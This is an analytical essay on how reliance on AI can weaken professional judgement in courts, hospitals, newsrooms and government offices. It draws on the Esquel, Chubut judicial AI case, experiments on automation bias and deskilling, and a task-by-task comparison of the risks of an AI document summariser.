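# How courts, hospitals, newsrooms and governments differ in the risks of depending on AI, and how human judgement can be protected

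## What does it mean for an institution to depend on AI, and whose autonomy is at stake?

Courts, hospitals, newsrooms and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that their staff once had to think through themselves, such as summarising a case file, reading a scan or drafting a letter of refusal. This often saves time and sometimes gives better results than people achieved unaided, but it can also leave an organisation less able to judge for itself. The potential harm depends on the organisation's purpose. A court owes people reasons for its decisions, a hospital owes patients good outcomes, a newsroom owes its audience verified and independent reporting, and a government owes citizens decisions they can contest.

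A robbery case in southern Argentina shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. On 4 June 2025 a criminal judge in Esquel, Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison. The main evidence was security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with photographs of the man, his clothes and his car. The defence had asked the judge to throw out both. He refused in section IV of his ruling. Just above that section was a line that an AI assistant had evidently produced: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

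The defence appealed over the evidence and the sentence without mentioning AI. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel found the stray line while checking the trial judge's reasons, and annulled the conviction on their own initiative. They did not know which assistant he had used or what he had asked it, so they could not trace how he had reached his conclusion, and they thought he had probably delegated the decision. They reasoned that, at the least, a judge who signs a ruling containing that line has not supervised the tool properly. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), issued two months before the judge signed the ruling, allow AI as an aid but require a trained person to review its output and forbid delegating the decision to it.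 The appeal judges admitted that without the stray line they would never have found out that he had used AI.

On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, revoked the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* and sent the original appeal to a new panel. It held that a reviewing court examines the reasons a judge gives in the ruling, not the materials he consulted. The decision belongs to the judge who signs it, and he is responsible for all of it. A breach of the AI rules voids a ruling only if it substantially damages a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm.

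The appeal judges could not tell who had decided the case, while for the highest court the signature settled the question. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, doubts that authorship is the right test. Judges have long signed texts that their clerks drafted, and nobody seriously argues that this deprives a defendant of a judge. He asks instead whether anyone can verify that the judge examined the draft critically and adopted its reasoning. Courts at least have a framework for checking this when a clerk writes the draft, because they appoint and supervise clerks and can ask them to explain themselves, but they have none for a judge's private exchange with a chatbot. He concedes that an overloaded judge may sign dozens of clerks' drafts unread, and that the stray line in Esquel exposed carelessness more than delegation, since a more careful judge could have delegated just as much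 undetected.

This seems the more useful question, and disclosure helps answer it, up to a point. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers in a dispute over the disclosure of documents, and he told the parties so in his ruling (Legal Futures, *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, 2025). He wrote that he had checked the summaries and had done no legal research with the tool. "I am the decision-maker," he added. His statement doesn't prove that he weighed the arguments himself, but it gives the parties something specific to check, which is whether his account of their submissions matches what they submitted.

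### What autonomy consists of

The Esquel judge may have given away what is usually called autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. A person has it if she can in practice choose goals that fit her own values and then act on them. The report divides autonomy into competence, authenticity and agency.

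Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. One of the disputes in Esquel was about cameras whose clocks were wrong. A judge who cannot follow that argument cannot decide what the footage proves, even if he is free to rule either way. Competence supports the other two parts, because a person needs it to endorse reasons knowingly and to carry out a choice.

Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a philosophical study of AI that advises decision-makers, argues that such influence can build up without the person noticing. In one experiment it describes, people wrote posts on whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. They were more likely than a control group to argue the assistant's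 side, and more likely to give its view as their own when asked afterwards. Only 30% noticed the slant when it went against their existing opinion, and only 10% when it agreed with them. The experiment measured opinions shortly after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasts.

Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. NarxCare, an AI system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted, shows how doctors can lose some of it. The system uses the patient's whole history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may know that the painkillers were for a dog and see no sign of addiction. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers, and then risk their licence and even prosecution, as Buijsman and colleagues recount. The doctor's understanding and values are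 intact, but the doctor has less freedom to act on them, mostly because of the penalties that people have attached to the system's advice.

Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who work with AI, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason AI's effects on it are hard to measure. Part of the problem is that official guidelines on AI use the word for separate concerns. Some are meant to stop AI systems from manipulating or deceiving people, and others to keep people in control of whether a machine makes a decision at all. Manipulation damages the inner side of autonomy, a person's own beliefs and wishes, while a loss of control damages the outer side, the options a person has and the power to take them. These problems need different remedies. Banning manipulative design would not help the doctor working under NarxCare, and writers who have not noticed that their opinions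 changed would not benefit from a button for overriding the AI.

A person can also lose autonomy in one line of work and keep it everywhere else. Buijsman and colleagues define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. Its two components are the competence to make informed judgements in the field and the ability to form values about the field that are genuinely one's own. This narrower idea suits professionals better than general autonomy does, since a radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided may still run the rest of her life well.

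They consider some of these losses harmless. A programmer who gets worse at coding alone may lose nothing that matters if they write better code with an AI assistant than they used to without one. People have accepted a similar loss of skill by using pocket calculators. They consider losses in decision-making, or in control over one's values, much more serious.

Drafting a ruling is hard to place on this scale. If the Esquel judge had already worked out why the evidence was valid and only wanted tidier prose, he resembles the programmer. If he had no answer until the assistant supplied one, he delegated the decision to it. The finished text could be the same either way. The appeal judges noticed that the disputed section reads as though he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was admissible, which is the wrong order. That is consistent with delegation, but a judge working alone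 in a hurry could make the same mistake.

### Whose autonomy

All of this concerns the professional who signs off on a decision. Much of the research on AI and autonomy is about the person the decision affects, such as a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm filters out or a prisoner who seeks parole. The organisation stands between the two, so at least three things can be lost: the professional's own judgement, the organisation's independence, and the say of the patient, litigant, reader or citizen.

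The organisation's stake is the easiest to overlook. Institutional independence is an organisation's freedom to decide by its own standards, without being steered by suppliers, officials or other outsiders. Giammalva Bonfigli observes that when a judge types the details of a case into an outside chatbot, they go to the servers of a private company, often a foreign one. A court can discipline a clerk who leaks a file, but it has no such power over the company. Organisations have some choice about which systems they use. The public prosecutor's office of Buenos Aires has been developing its own system, Prometea, since 2017. It runs on state servers, and auditors can examine it. McNall worked with Copilot through the British judiciary's secure accounts, which keep the data private, although the product remains Microsoft's. Such accounts do little to reduce supplier dependence, which means reliance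 on an outside company's AI that the organisation cannot easily inspect, replace or do without.

These interests can conflict, as they did in Chubut. The appeal judges wanted a record of what the judge had asked the assistant, because otherwise the parties could not follow his reasoning or challenge it. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut replied that a judge's deliberation is secret, and that a duty to account for his materials would harm his independence and his freedom to decide. Full disclosure would give the defendant more of a say than secrecy does, but would leave the judge somewhat less independent.

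In a hospital, AI might give patients more autonomy than it takes from doctors. Suppose a clinic gives its patients an AI system that sets out every accepted treatment for their condition, with each one's chances of success and side effects. Doctors would lose some of their power to steer patients towards the treatment they themselves prefer, but patients would gain a choice they did not really have before. Someone who measured only the doctors' discretion would report a loss of autonomy and miss the patients' gain.

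### Use, reliance and dependence

An organisation uses AI when the tool is part of its work. It relies on AI when its people act on the output instead of doing work they would otherwise have done. It depends on AI when, without the tool, it could no longer do its work to the required standard in the time it has. We can tell these apart by asking what would happen if the tool were taken away.

McNall relied on Copilot's summaries after checking them. Without Copilot he would have read the papers and written his own summaries, more slowly, and since this was his first ruling with AI, he had had little time to lose the skill. Prometea suggests rulings in repetitive disputes, mostly claims for health care, and an official reviews each suggestion. With it, the prosecutor's office got through 1,000 files in 45 days instead of the usual 174. If the system failed, the office would presumably go back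 to 174 days, which it could manage as long as it still had its staff and they still knew the work. If it had meanwhile let half of them go, or stopped training new ones, the same failure would leave it with files that nobody could decide. The software would be the same in both cases, so dependence comes largely from what an organisation does when it adopts a tool, such as whether it keeps and trains its staff.

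The withdrawal test needs careful interpretation, because output nearly always drops when a useful tool is removed. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of students who reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI tool. The students gave concrete and relevant suggestions with the prompts, but once the researchers removed the tool, their comments became shorter and more generic, and more of them needed revision. This shows that the prompts had contributed much of the comments' quality, but not that the students had lost any skill, and Buijsman and colleagues say that perhaps they had not.

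Detecting a loss of skill also requires knowing how well people performed before they had the tool. Suppose a team of auditors caught 80 of 100 errors before adopting AI and 90 with it. If they catch 80 after the AI is removed, they have lost only its help, but if they catch 60, their own skills have declined.

### Institutions and organisations

An institution, as the term is used here, is the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine. An organisation is a body that carries out those norms, such as a court or a hospital, though everyday speech calls these institutions too. The appeal court in Esquel is an organisation, while the expectation that a judge gives reasons and answers for them belongs to the institution of law. If one judge pastes in a chatbot's text, the trouble may stay inside his court. But the highest court of a province shapes the norm when it rules that judges need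 not record which tools they used and makes that standard binding on the panel that rehears the appeal.

The distinction matters because an organisation can, with effort, give up a tool, while a norm binds even people who never chose it. Where doctors can lose their licences for deviating from NarxCare's advice, following that advice has become part of what counts as proper prescribing, and a clinic that trusts its own doctors more cannot protect them from this penalty. An institution depends on AI when the norms of its field include using the tool, so that no single organisation can give it up without unacceptable consequences.

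Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person so that one does less of the thinking oneself. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or accepting any output without the checking that the stakes call for. The Esquel signature was overreliance in the second sense, whether or not the ruling was correct. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it.

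Deskilling is a practitioner's loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling happens when trainees don't acquire a skill because a tool did the work they would have learned it from. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system. A reliance drill is a planned test of whether staff notice and correct faulty AI output, such as an invented citation that a supervisor has slipped into a draft.

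## How does relying on AI weaken judgement inside an organisation?

If a supervisor slips an invented citation into an AI-generated draft, it may go unnoticed for five reasons, which can arise in almost any workplace. Staff may trust the draft because a tool produced it, which is called automation bias. Experienced people may have lost the skill of checking it, and trainees may never have learned it. Managers may have set workloads that leave no time to check. And if every office nearby uses the same model, colleagues elsewhere may have made the same mistake and see nothing odd.

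### Accepting wrong output

Automation bias is older than today's AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in settings such as aviation, people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the second kind of error in a task close to office work. The researchers showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things at random: whether people who flagged an error also had to type in the right figure, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of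 participants would earn a bonus. They scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

People who had to type in the right figure flagged fewer errors than people who only had to flag them, though Beck and colleagues call this a weak tendency. The people who typed in corrections did no worse overall, because they also raised fewer false alarms. They handled 68% of the tables correctly, against 66% for the other group. The extra effort seems to have made people more inclined to leave figures alone, whether the figures were right or wrong.

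Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it favourably let more errors through. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made any real difference, although Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience of a system strongly affected how people used it later.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI figures, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. Shaw and Nave (2026) included such a comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right, while those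 with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Participants with access consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong they followed it about four times in five. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Wrong advice can also stop people from saying "I don't know" when they should. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped giving that answer. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Losing the "I don't know" may be worse for an organisation than an ordinary mistake, since a clerk who admits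 to being unsure will usually ask someone.

The same deference can carry an AI's bias into decisions about people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI that favoured some races over others. Without suggestions, they showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

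Most of these participants had little reason to care about the result, and financial incentives sometimes help. Shaw and Nave ran a version in which people earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, against 20% in the comparison group. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect, perhaps because only the top tenth could win it, or because the participants were already trying hard. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their result doesn't show which one caused the improvement. If it was the feedback, the improvement may not carry over to offices where nobody finds out for years, if ever, that a decision was wrong.

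Professionals doing their own jobs seem less likely to trust AI too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in the studies of this kind that did find it. Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

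Expertise does not fully protect judgement, though. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of marked schoolwork. In one version, the pupil had received 5 out of 10 but deserved 8, and a checklist showed that four of the five answers were correct. When teachers believed a colleague had given the mark, their own marks were about 1.4 points away from the fair one. When they believed an AI had given it, the gap was 22% larger. For marks that were too generous, it made no clear difference whether teachers believed the marker was a colleague or an AI. This suggests that teachers deferred a good deal to existing marks from either source, and somewhat more to harsh marks they attributed to AI.

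### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

An organisation's staff could lose their judgement even if they had no automation bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single acts of overreliance from overdependence, a lasting habit of using the tool in place of one's own thinking. Either can occur without the other. A benefits officer who accepts a tool's calculations only when they are right may still, after three years, be unable to do them herself. She will then find it harder to tell when the tool is wrong, and will have more reason to defer to it.

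There is some direct evidence of this kind of deskilling, including a study in which doctors detected fewer tumours without AI after working with it for some months. Other evidence is weaker. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on critical thinking, but people who think less critically may use AI more. Relying on AI may also reduce motivation. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better while working with generative AI, then felt more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

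Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about people relying on language models than on calculators. They consider the loss of mental arithmetic minor because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow, whereas people use language models for reasoning, writing and judgement all at once. If those abilities weaken, a person may also become worse at deciding whether to believe the model. This argument is about what could happen and doesn't show that it has. It also depends on models being less dependable than calculators, which becomes less true as models improve.

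Trainees, unlike experienced staff, have no earlier skill to recover. While the European Union's AI Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that people who trust AI above their own judgement "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, is hard for an employer to notice because a trainee with a good tool may hand in work as good as a veteran's. The difference appears when the tool makes a mistake that takes knowledge to spot.

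In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The participants were crowdworkers who had just read a short tutorial, but a trainee who has only ever read finished drafts might have much the same trouble. The organisation might not notice the problem until the people who learned the work by hand have retired.

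### No time left to check

Suppose an official decides ten applications in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 minutes for each. Her office buys a tool that drafts a decision in a minute. She could now spend 20 minutes checking each draft and be done by lunchtime. But her manager sees that she has time to spare and raises the target to 40 a day. That leaves her 12 minutes to read each file and check the draft. A colleague who insists on 20 minutes now looks slow. Once the office has cut its staff to match the new target, it can't easily return to the old one.

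Judgement can weaken even when nobody trusts the tool too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias has organisational causes as well as individual ones, and the tool's supplier doesn't control the targets an organisation sets. Faster work doesn't have to be careless. Much of the time that Prometea saved the prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires may have been routine typing. Judgement is at risk when managers also count the time staff need for checking as time saved.

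Shaw and Nave tested part of this by giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. On questions they had to answer without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. But people under time pressure did not consult it more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time. Time pressure seems to have hurt their own reasoning without making them trust the chatbot more. A few minutes of time pressure are a poor guide to the effects of a year of quotas, when people also get tired and learn which steps they can skip.

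### The same mistake everywhere

The damage can also spread beyond one organisation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that many organisations in a critical sector may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. People make mistakes too, but theirs are more scattered. Beck and colleagues cite research on labelling text in which people's unaided errors were fairly random, while errors made with machine suggestions followed a pattern.

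Organisations catch mistakes by comparing judgements, which works less well when everyone relies on the same tool. If two officials each got 5% of cases wrong, independently of each other, both would be wrong about the same case only once in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If both instead copied a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would both be wrong once in 20, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The real difference is smaller, because officials share training and rulebooks and so are never fully independent. Beck and colleagues warn that judging quality by how often reviewers agree overstates it when all the reviewers have seen the same suggestion.

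Buying from different suppliers may help less than hoped, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems seem to process information in similar ways. Shared tools do have the advantage that one repair can correct a fault in every office, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes years. But someone has to find the fault first, and that takes a person who can still reach an answer without the tool.

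### Counting the errors that slip through

A small formula shows how these mechanisms combine. If an office handles N cases, the tool gets a share e of them wrong, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors, then the number of errors that slip through is

N × e × (1 − d).

Automation bias, lost skill, missing skill and haste all lower d. The numbers below are invented and assume 1,000 cases.

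| Situation | Tool's error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (d) | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised reviewers | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Reviewers out of practice | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Out of practice, better tool | 2% | 40% | 12 |
| Out of practice, much better tool | 1% | 40% | 6 |
| Out of practice, tool fails | 20% | 40% | 120 |
| Practised reviewers, tool fails | 20% | 80% | 40 |

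Reviewers who catch 40% of errors let through three times as many as reviewers who catch 80%, whatever the tool's error rate. A better tool can hide this difference, so average results can improve for years while the organisation becomes less able to cope with a failure. At an error rate of 2%, the office is almost back to its original 10 errors per 1,000 cases, and at 1% it lets through fewer than it originally did. A manager who watches only the final results would see steady progress. But if a faulty update, or a new law that the model does not reflect, raises the error rate to 20%, then 120 errors get through, compared with 40 if the staff had kept in practice.

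In practice d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, also depends on which errors the tool makes. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors, half of them slips and half misunderstandings of the rules, and reviewers catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the misunderstandings, the rates that Beck and colleagues measured. About 22 errors get through. If the supplier then eliminates every slip, the tool makes half as many errors, but about 17 still get through because the remaining errors are harder to catch. The share caught drops from 56% to 31%, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job.

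The formula leaves out false alarms, which can outweigh everything else when a tool is good. If the tool is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and a suspicious reviewer wrongly "corrects" 2% of those, she adds about 20 mistakes to the tool's 10. Staff therefore need to be able to tell good output from bad, and telling them to distrust the output does not solve the problem.

### Does the freed attention make up for it?

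Defenders of cognitive offloading would say that this argument leaves out the gains. Staff who no longer add up figures or summarise files can concentrate on the cases that need their attention, and Bengio and colleagues agree that offloading can free mental resources and make work more efficient. An official who spends her mornings on three difficult appeals instead of 30 routine forms may well develop better judgement than she had before. With any given tool, practised reviewers will let fewer errors through than unpractised ones, so this defence depends on what people do with the time they save.

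The time AI saves doesn't always lead to better work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether social-science findings can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams without AI. The study covered one demanding task, and AI tools are improving quickly. In other work, the time saved could be worth far more than the lost practice.

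An employer could test this by introducing a tool in some offices, chosen at random, a year or two before the others. Researchers would record where the saved hours went and test staff in both groups before the change and at intervals afterwards. The tests would measure how well people handled hard cases with the tool, how well they handled ordinary cases without it, and how many planted errors they caught, including errors that only someone who knows the rules would notice. If offloading works as its defenders hope, results on hard cases should improve and the share of planted errors caught should hold steady. If judgement is weakening, that share should fall and results on hard cases should not improve. Researchers would need to follow trainees for longer, until they were doing the work their seniors do now. Few such long-term studies exist, according to Bengio and colleagues, and they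 get harder to run as fewer offices remain without AI.

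## Why does the same tool pose different risks in different institutions?

An experiment that compares offices with and without AI needs results that researchers can count. Hospitals have some, since they record who recovered and who died, but courts have few, because nobody keeps a list of the cases they should have decided differently. This also makes it hard for a court to tell whether a new tool is causing mistakes.

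The risk of an AI tool depends on how it is used as well as on the technology. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) sorts public-sector AI by kind of system, with general-purpose models in one class and agents that pursue complex goals in another. One of its examples is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to guide business owners through local rules. The city used outside companies' models and did not test them enough on those rules. The same models could have drafted the city's newsletters with much less risk.

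### What managers can observe

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see what the work achieves.

In a production organisation, managers can observe both the work and its results. The Law & Liberty essay *Competency in Administration* gives the example of the Social Security Administration, which sends out benefit cheques that managers can count and check. In a procedural organisation, managers can observe the work but not its results. A safety inspectorate knows how many factories its inspectors visited and whether they followed the manual, but not how many accidents they prevented. In a craft organisation, managers can observe the results but not the work. Army commanders can't watch every platoon, but they find out who won the battle. In a coping organisation, managers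 can observe neither very well. Much of a diplomat's work is observing and reporting, and it is hard to say what any one diplomat's reports achieved.

AI errors are easier to miss in some of these organisations than in others. If AI miscalculates benefit payments, auditors can find the error by recalculating a sample. Errors are harder to find in an inspectorate, because managers check that every box in a report is filled in, and AI can fill them in without any inspector having thought about the report. In a craft organisation, bad results eventually show, though it may be unclear whether the staff or the tool caused them. A coping organisation may get no warning. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, considers AI safe for forecasts that people check against reality every day, but not for drafting the options in a ministerial brief, because no later event shows that the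 wording was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues expect overreliance to be harder to detect where there is no clear standard for a correct answer.

Surgery is craft work. Mintzberg points out in *Understanding Organizations Finally* that no surgeon relies on a manager for instructions in the operating theatre. Paying benefits is production work, but deciding whether a claimant is fit for a job is closer to procedural work. Courts combine the procedural and coping types. Anyone can check that a judge heard both sides and gave reasons, but nobody can watch the judge deliberate or measure whether the ruling was just. Newsrooms are mostly private and so fall outside Wilson's subject, but they resemble coping organisations. An editor sees the finished story but few of the phone calls behind it, and can hardly measure whether readers are better informed.

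Even results that look measurable can mislead. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, warned that a hospital's recovery rate may reflect how patients look after themselves more than how they were treated. Moore (2016), in *Operational Management in the Public Sector (I)*, explains this by distinguishing outputs, such as treatments given, which an agency largely controls, from outcomes, which also depend on causes beyond its control. A steady recovery rate after a hospital buys AI is therefore weak evidence that its doctors judge as well as they used to.

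### When experience makes people reliable

Wilson's types concern what managers can see, not whether the staff's judgement is good. Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, worked out an answer to that second question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other experts. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

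They concluded that expert intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain real clues to what is happening, and people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. They had seen many sick infants and had soon found out which ones were infected. Experts who make long-term political forecasts lack both advantages, and in a study that ran for about 15 years they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

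Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. To check, he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges, accountants and test pilots, and poor performance among court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

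Research comparing professionals with statistical formulas weakens the case for protecting human judgement everywhere. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein think lenders were right to replace loan officers with algorithms, because this made decisions faster and fairer. An organisation whose staff never had reliable judgement on a task loses little accuracy by handing that task to a good tool.

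But people also need feedback to learn when to trust the tool. A nurse who finds out by evening that the morning's AI warning was false can gradually learn the tool's weak spots, but an official who never hears about its mistakes has no way to do so. Staff may therefore be least able to tell when AI fails in the offices where it could improve most on human judgement. Kahneman and Klein wanted people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but they also warned of automation bias.

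### One summariser, four readers

Suppose a judge, a ward doctor, a reporter and a benefits officer all use the same AI tool to summarise documents, and it leaves out one relevant fact in fifty. If a file contains 20 relevant facts and the omissions are independent, about a third of the summaries will lack at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An omission is harder to spot than a wrong figure because nothing on the page looks odd. To notice it, the reader has to know the original document or go back to it.

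The judge's summary leaves out an email in which a buyer agreed to late delivery. The doctor's summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The reporter's summary of a town council audit leaves out a note that the auditors withdrew their finding of misspending. The benefits officer's summary leaves out that a claimant's lodger moved out in March, so he counts rent she no longer receives.

How these omissions matter depends on the answers to six questions about the organisation. Does it produce an outcome or a reasoned decision? How soon do its errors show? Can they be undone? Who can contest them? Must the organisation be independent and, if so, of whom? Who answers for a mistake?

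The doctor mainly owes her patient a good outcome, so if he never needed penicillin, the missing allergy does no harm. The judge owes the parties a reasoned decision, so overlooking the email is a fault even if the seller would have lost anyway, because the seller was entitled to an answer about it. The reporter's position is closer to the judge's, because she is at fault for not verifying her story even if the council turns out to have misspent the money. The benefits officer owes the claimant both the right amount and reasons she can check. A summariser that missed only one fact in 5,000 would remove most of the danger on the ward. It would do less for the court, because the loser could still ask whether the judge had weighed her arguments or only read a summary of them.

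An allergic reaction usually shows within minutes or hours. The council will probably complain within a day or two of publication. The judge may hear of the email months later, if the seller appeals, and the benefits officer may never hear about the lodger. If he handles 40 claims a day, about 13 of his summaries will be incomplete, and many of those claimants will accept the result. He could easily take their silence as a sign that the tool works. The doctor's feedback can also be slow, since a summary that omits a patient's gradual weight loss could delay a cancer diagnosis by months.

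Hospitals make many mistakes that they can't reverse, so quick feedback helps the next patient more than the one who has already had the penicillin. A higher court can order the buyer to pay, though in a criminal case it can't give back time spent in prison. The newspaper can print a correction, but many readers of the original story will miss it. The benefits office can pay what it owes, but by then the claimant may have lost her home.

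The seller has a good chance of contesting the omission because she knows about the email, probably has a lawyer, and can appeal. The council knows that the auditors withdrew their finding and can say so publicly. The patient may be unconscious and unable to object. The claimant can also appeal, but she first has to work out from the decision letter that the office counted rent she no longer gets. If the letter gives only a total, she may not realise there is anything to contest.

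Independence matters because omissions might not always be accidental, as they have been in the examples so far. Suppose a justice ministry bought the judge's summariser and told the supplier what to count as relevant. The tool could still miss one fact in fifty, but the missing facts might tend to be those that hurt the government, which is often a party in court. The reporter would have the same worry about a tool from a company she covers. But a ministry that sets the rules for a benefits summariser is usually doing its job, because benefits officers are supposed to carry out an elected government's policy, within the law. *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations* draws on an older distinction between organisations such as hospitals, where professionals largely set and enforce their own standards, and those such as welfare agencies, where they work under administrators.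 If a hospital lets an insurer or a supplier decide what its doctors see, it gives up a freedom that a benefits office never had.

The judge signs his ruling and answers for it, at least formally, as Chubut's highest court insisted in the Esquel case. The doctor can lose her licence, and patients can sue her hospital. The newspaper's editor and publisher answer for the story. The benefits decision probably carries the agency's name, but the officer, his manager and the supplier can each blame the others. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call arrangements in which responsibility gets lost like this "ethics sinks". They argue that these sinks come from how people design the organisation and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. The design may also change who makes the decision. Young, Bullock and Lecy write in *Artificial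 Discretion as a Tool of Governance* that discretion was already moving from front-line officials to the people who run automated systems, and that AI is speeding this up. Whoever told the summariser which household changes to report may have had more influence on the claim than the officer.

The table gives typical answers, which vary between countries.

| Question | Court | Hospital | Newsroom | Government office |
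|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome or reasoned decision? | Reasoned decision | Mainly an outcome | Verified account, closer to a reasoned decision | Both |
| How soon do errors show? | Months later, on appeal, or never | Minutes to years | Often days, if someone who knows the facts objects | Often never, unless the citizen complains |
| Can they be undone? | Money usually, prison time never | Often not | Partly, by a correction | Payments yes, their consequences less easily |
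| Who can contest them? | The parties, often with lawyers | Patients and families, often with little medical knowledge | People in the story, rivals and readers | The citizen, often without help |
| Independent of whom? | Government, parties and suppliers | Drug companies, insurers and suppliers | Owners, advertisers, officials and suppliers | Private interests and suppliers, but not elected government |
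| Who answers? | The judge who signs | The clinician and the hospital | The editor and publisher | The agency, seldom a named official |

### Where the comparison breaks down

The columns are too broad for many purchasing decisions. One hospital may have a billing department that does production work, surgeons who practise a craft, and psychiatrists who often can't tell for months whether a treatment has helped. An AI tool that is safe in billing may be dangerous on the psychiatric ward. It therefore makes more sense to ask the six questions about each task than about the whole hospital, even when one doctor does several of the tasks.

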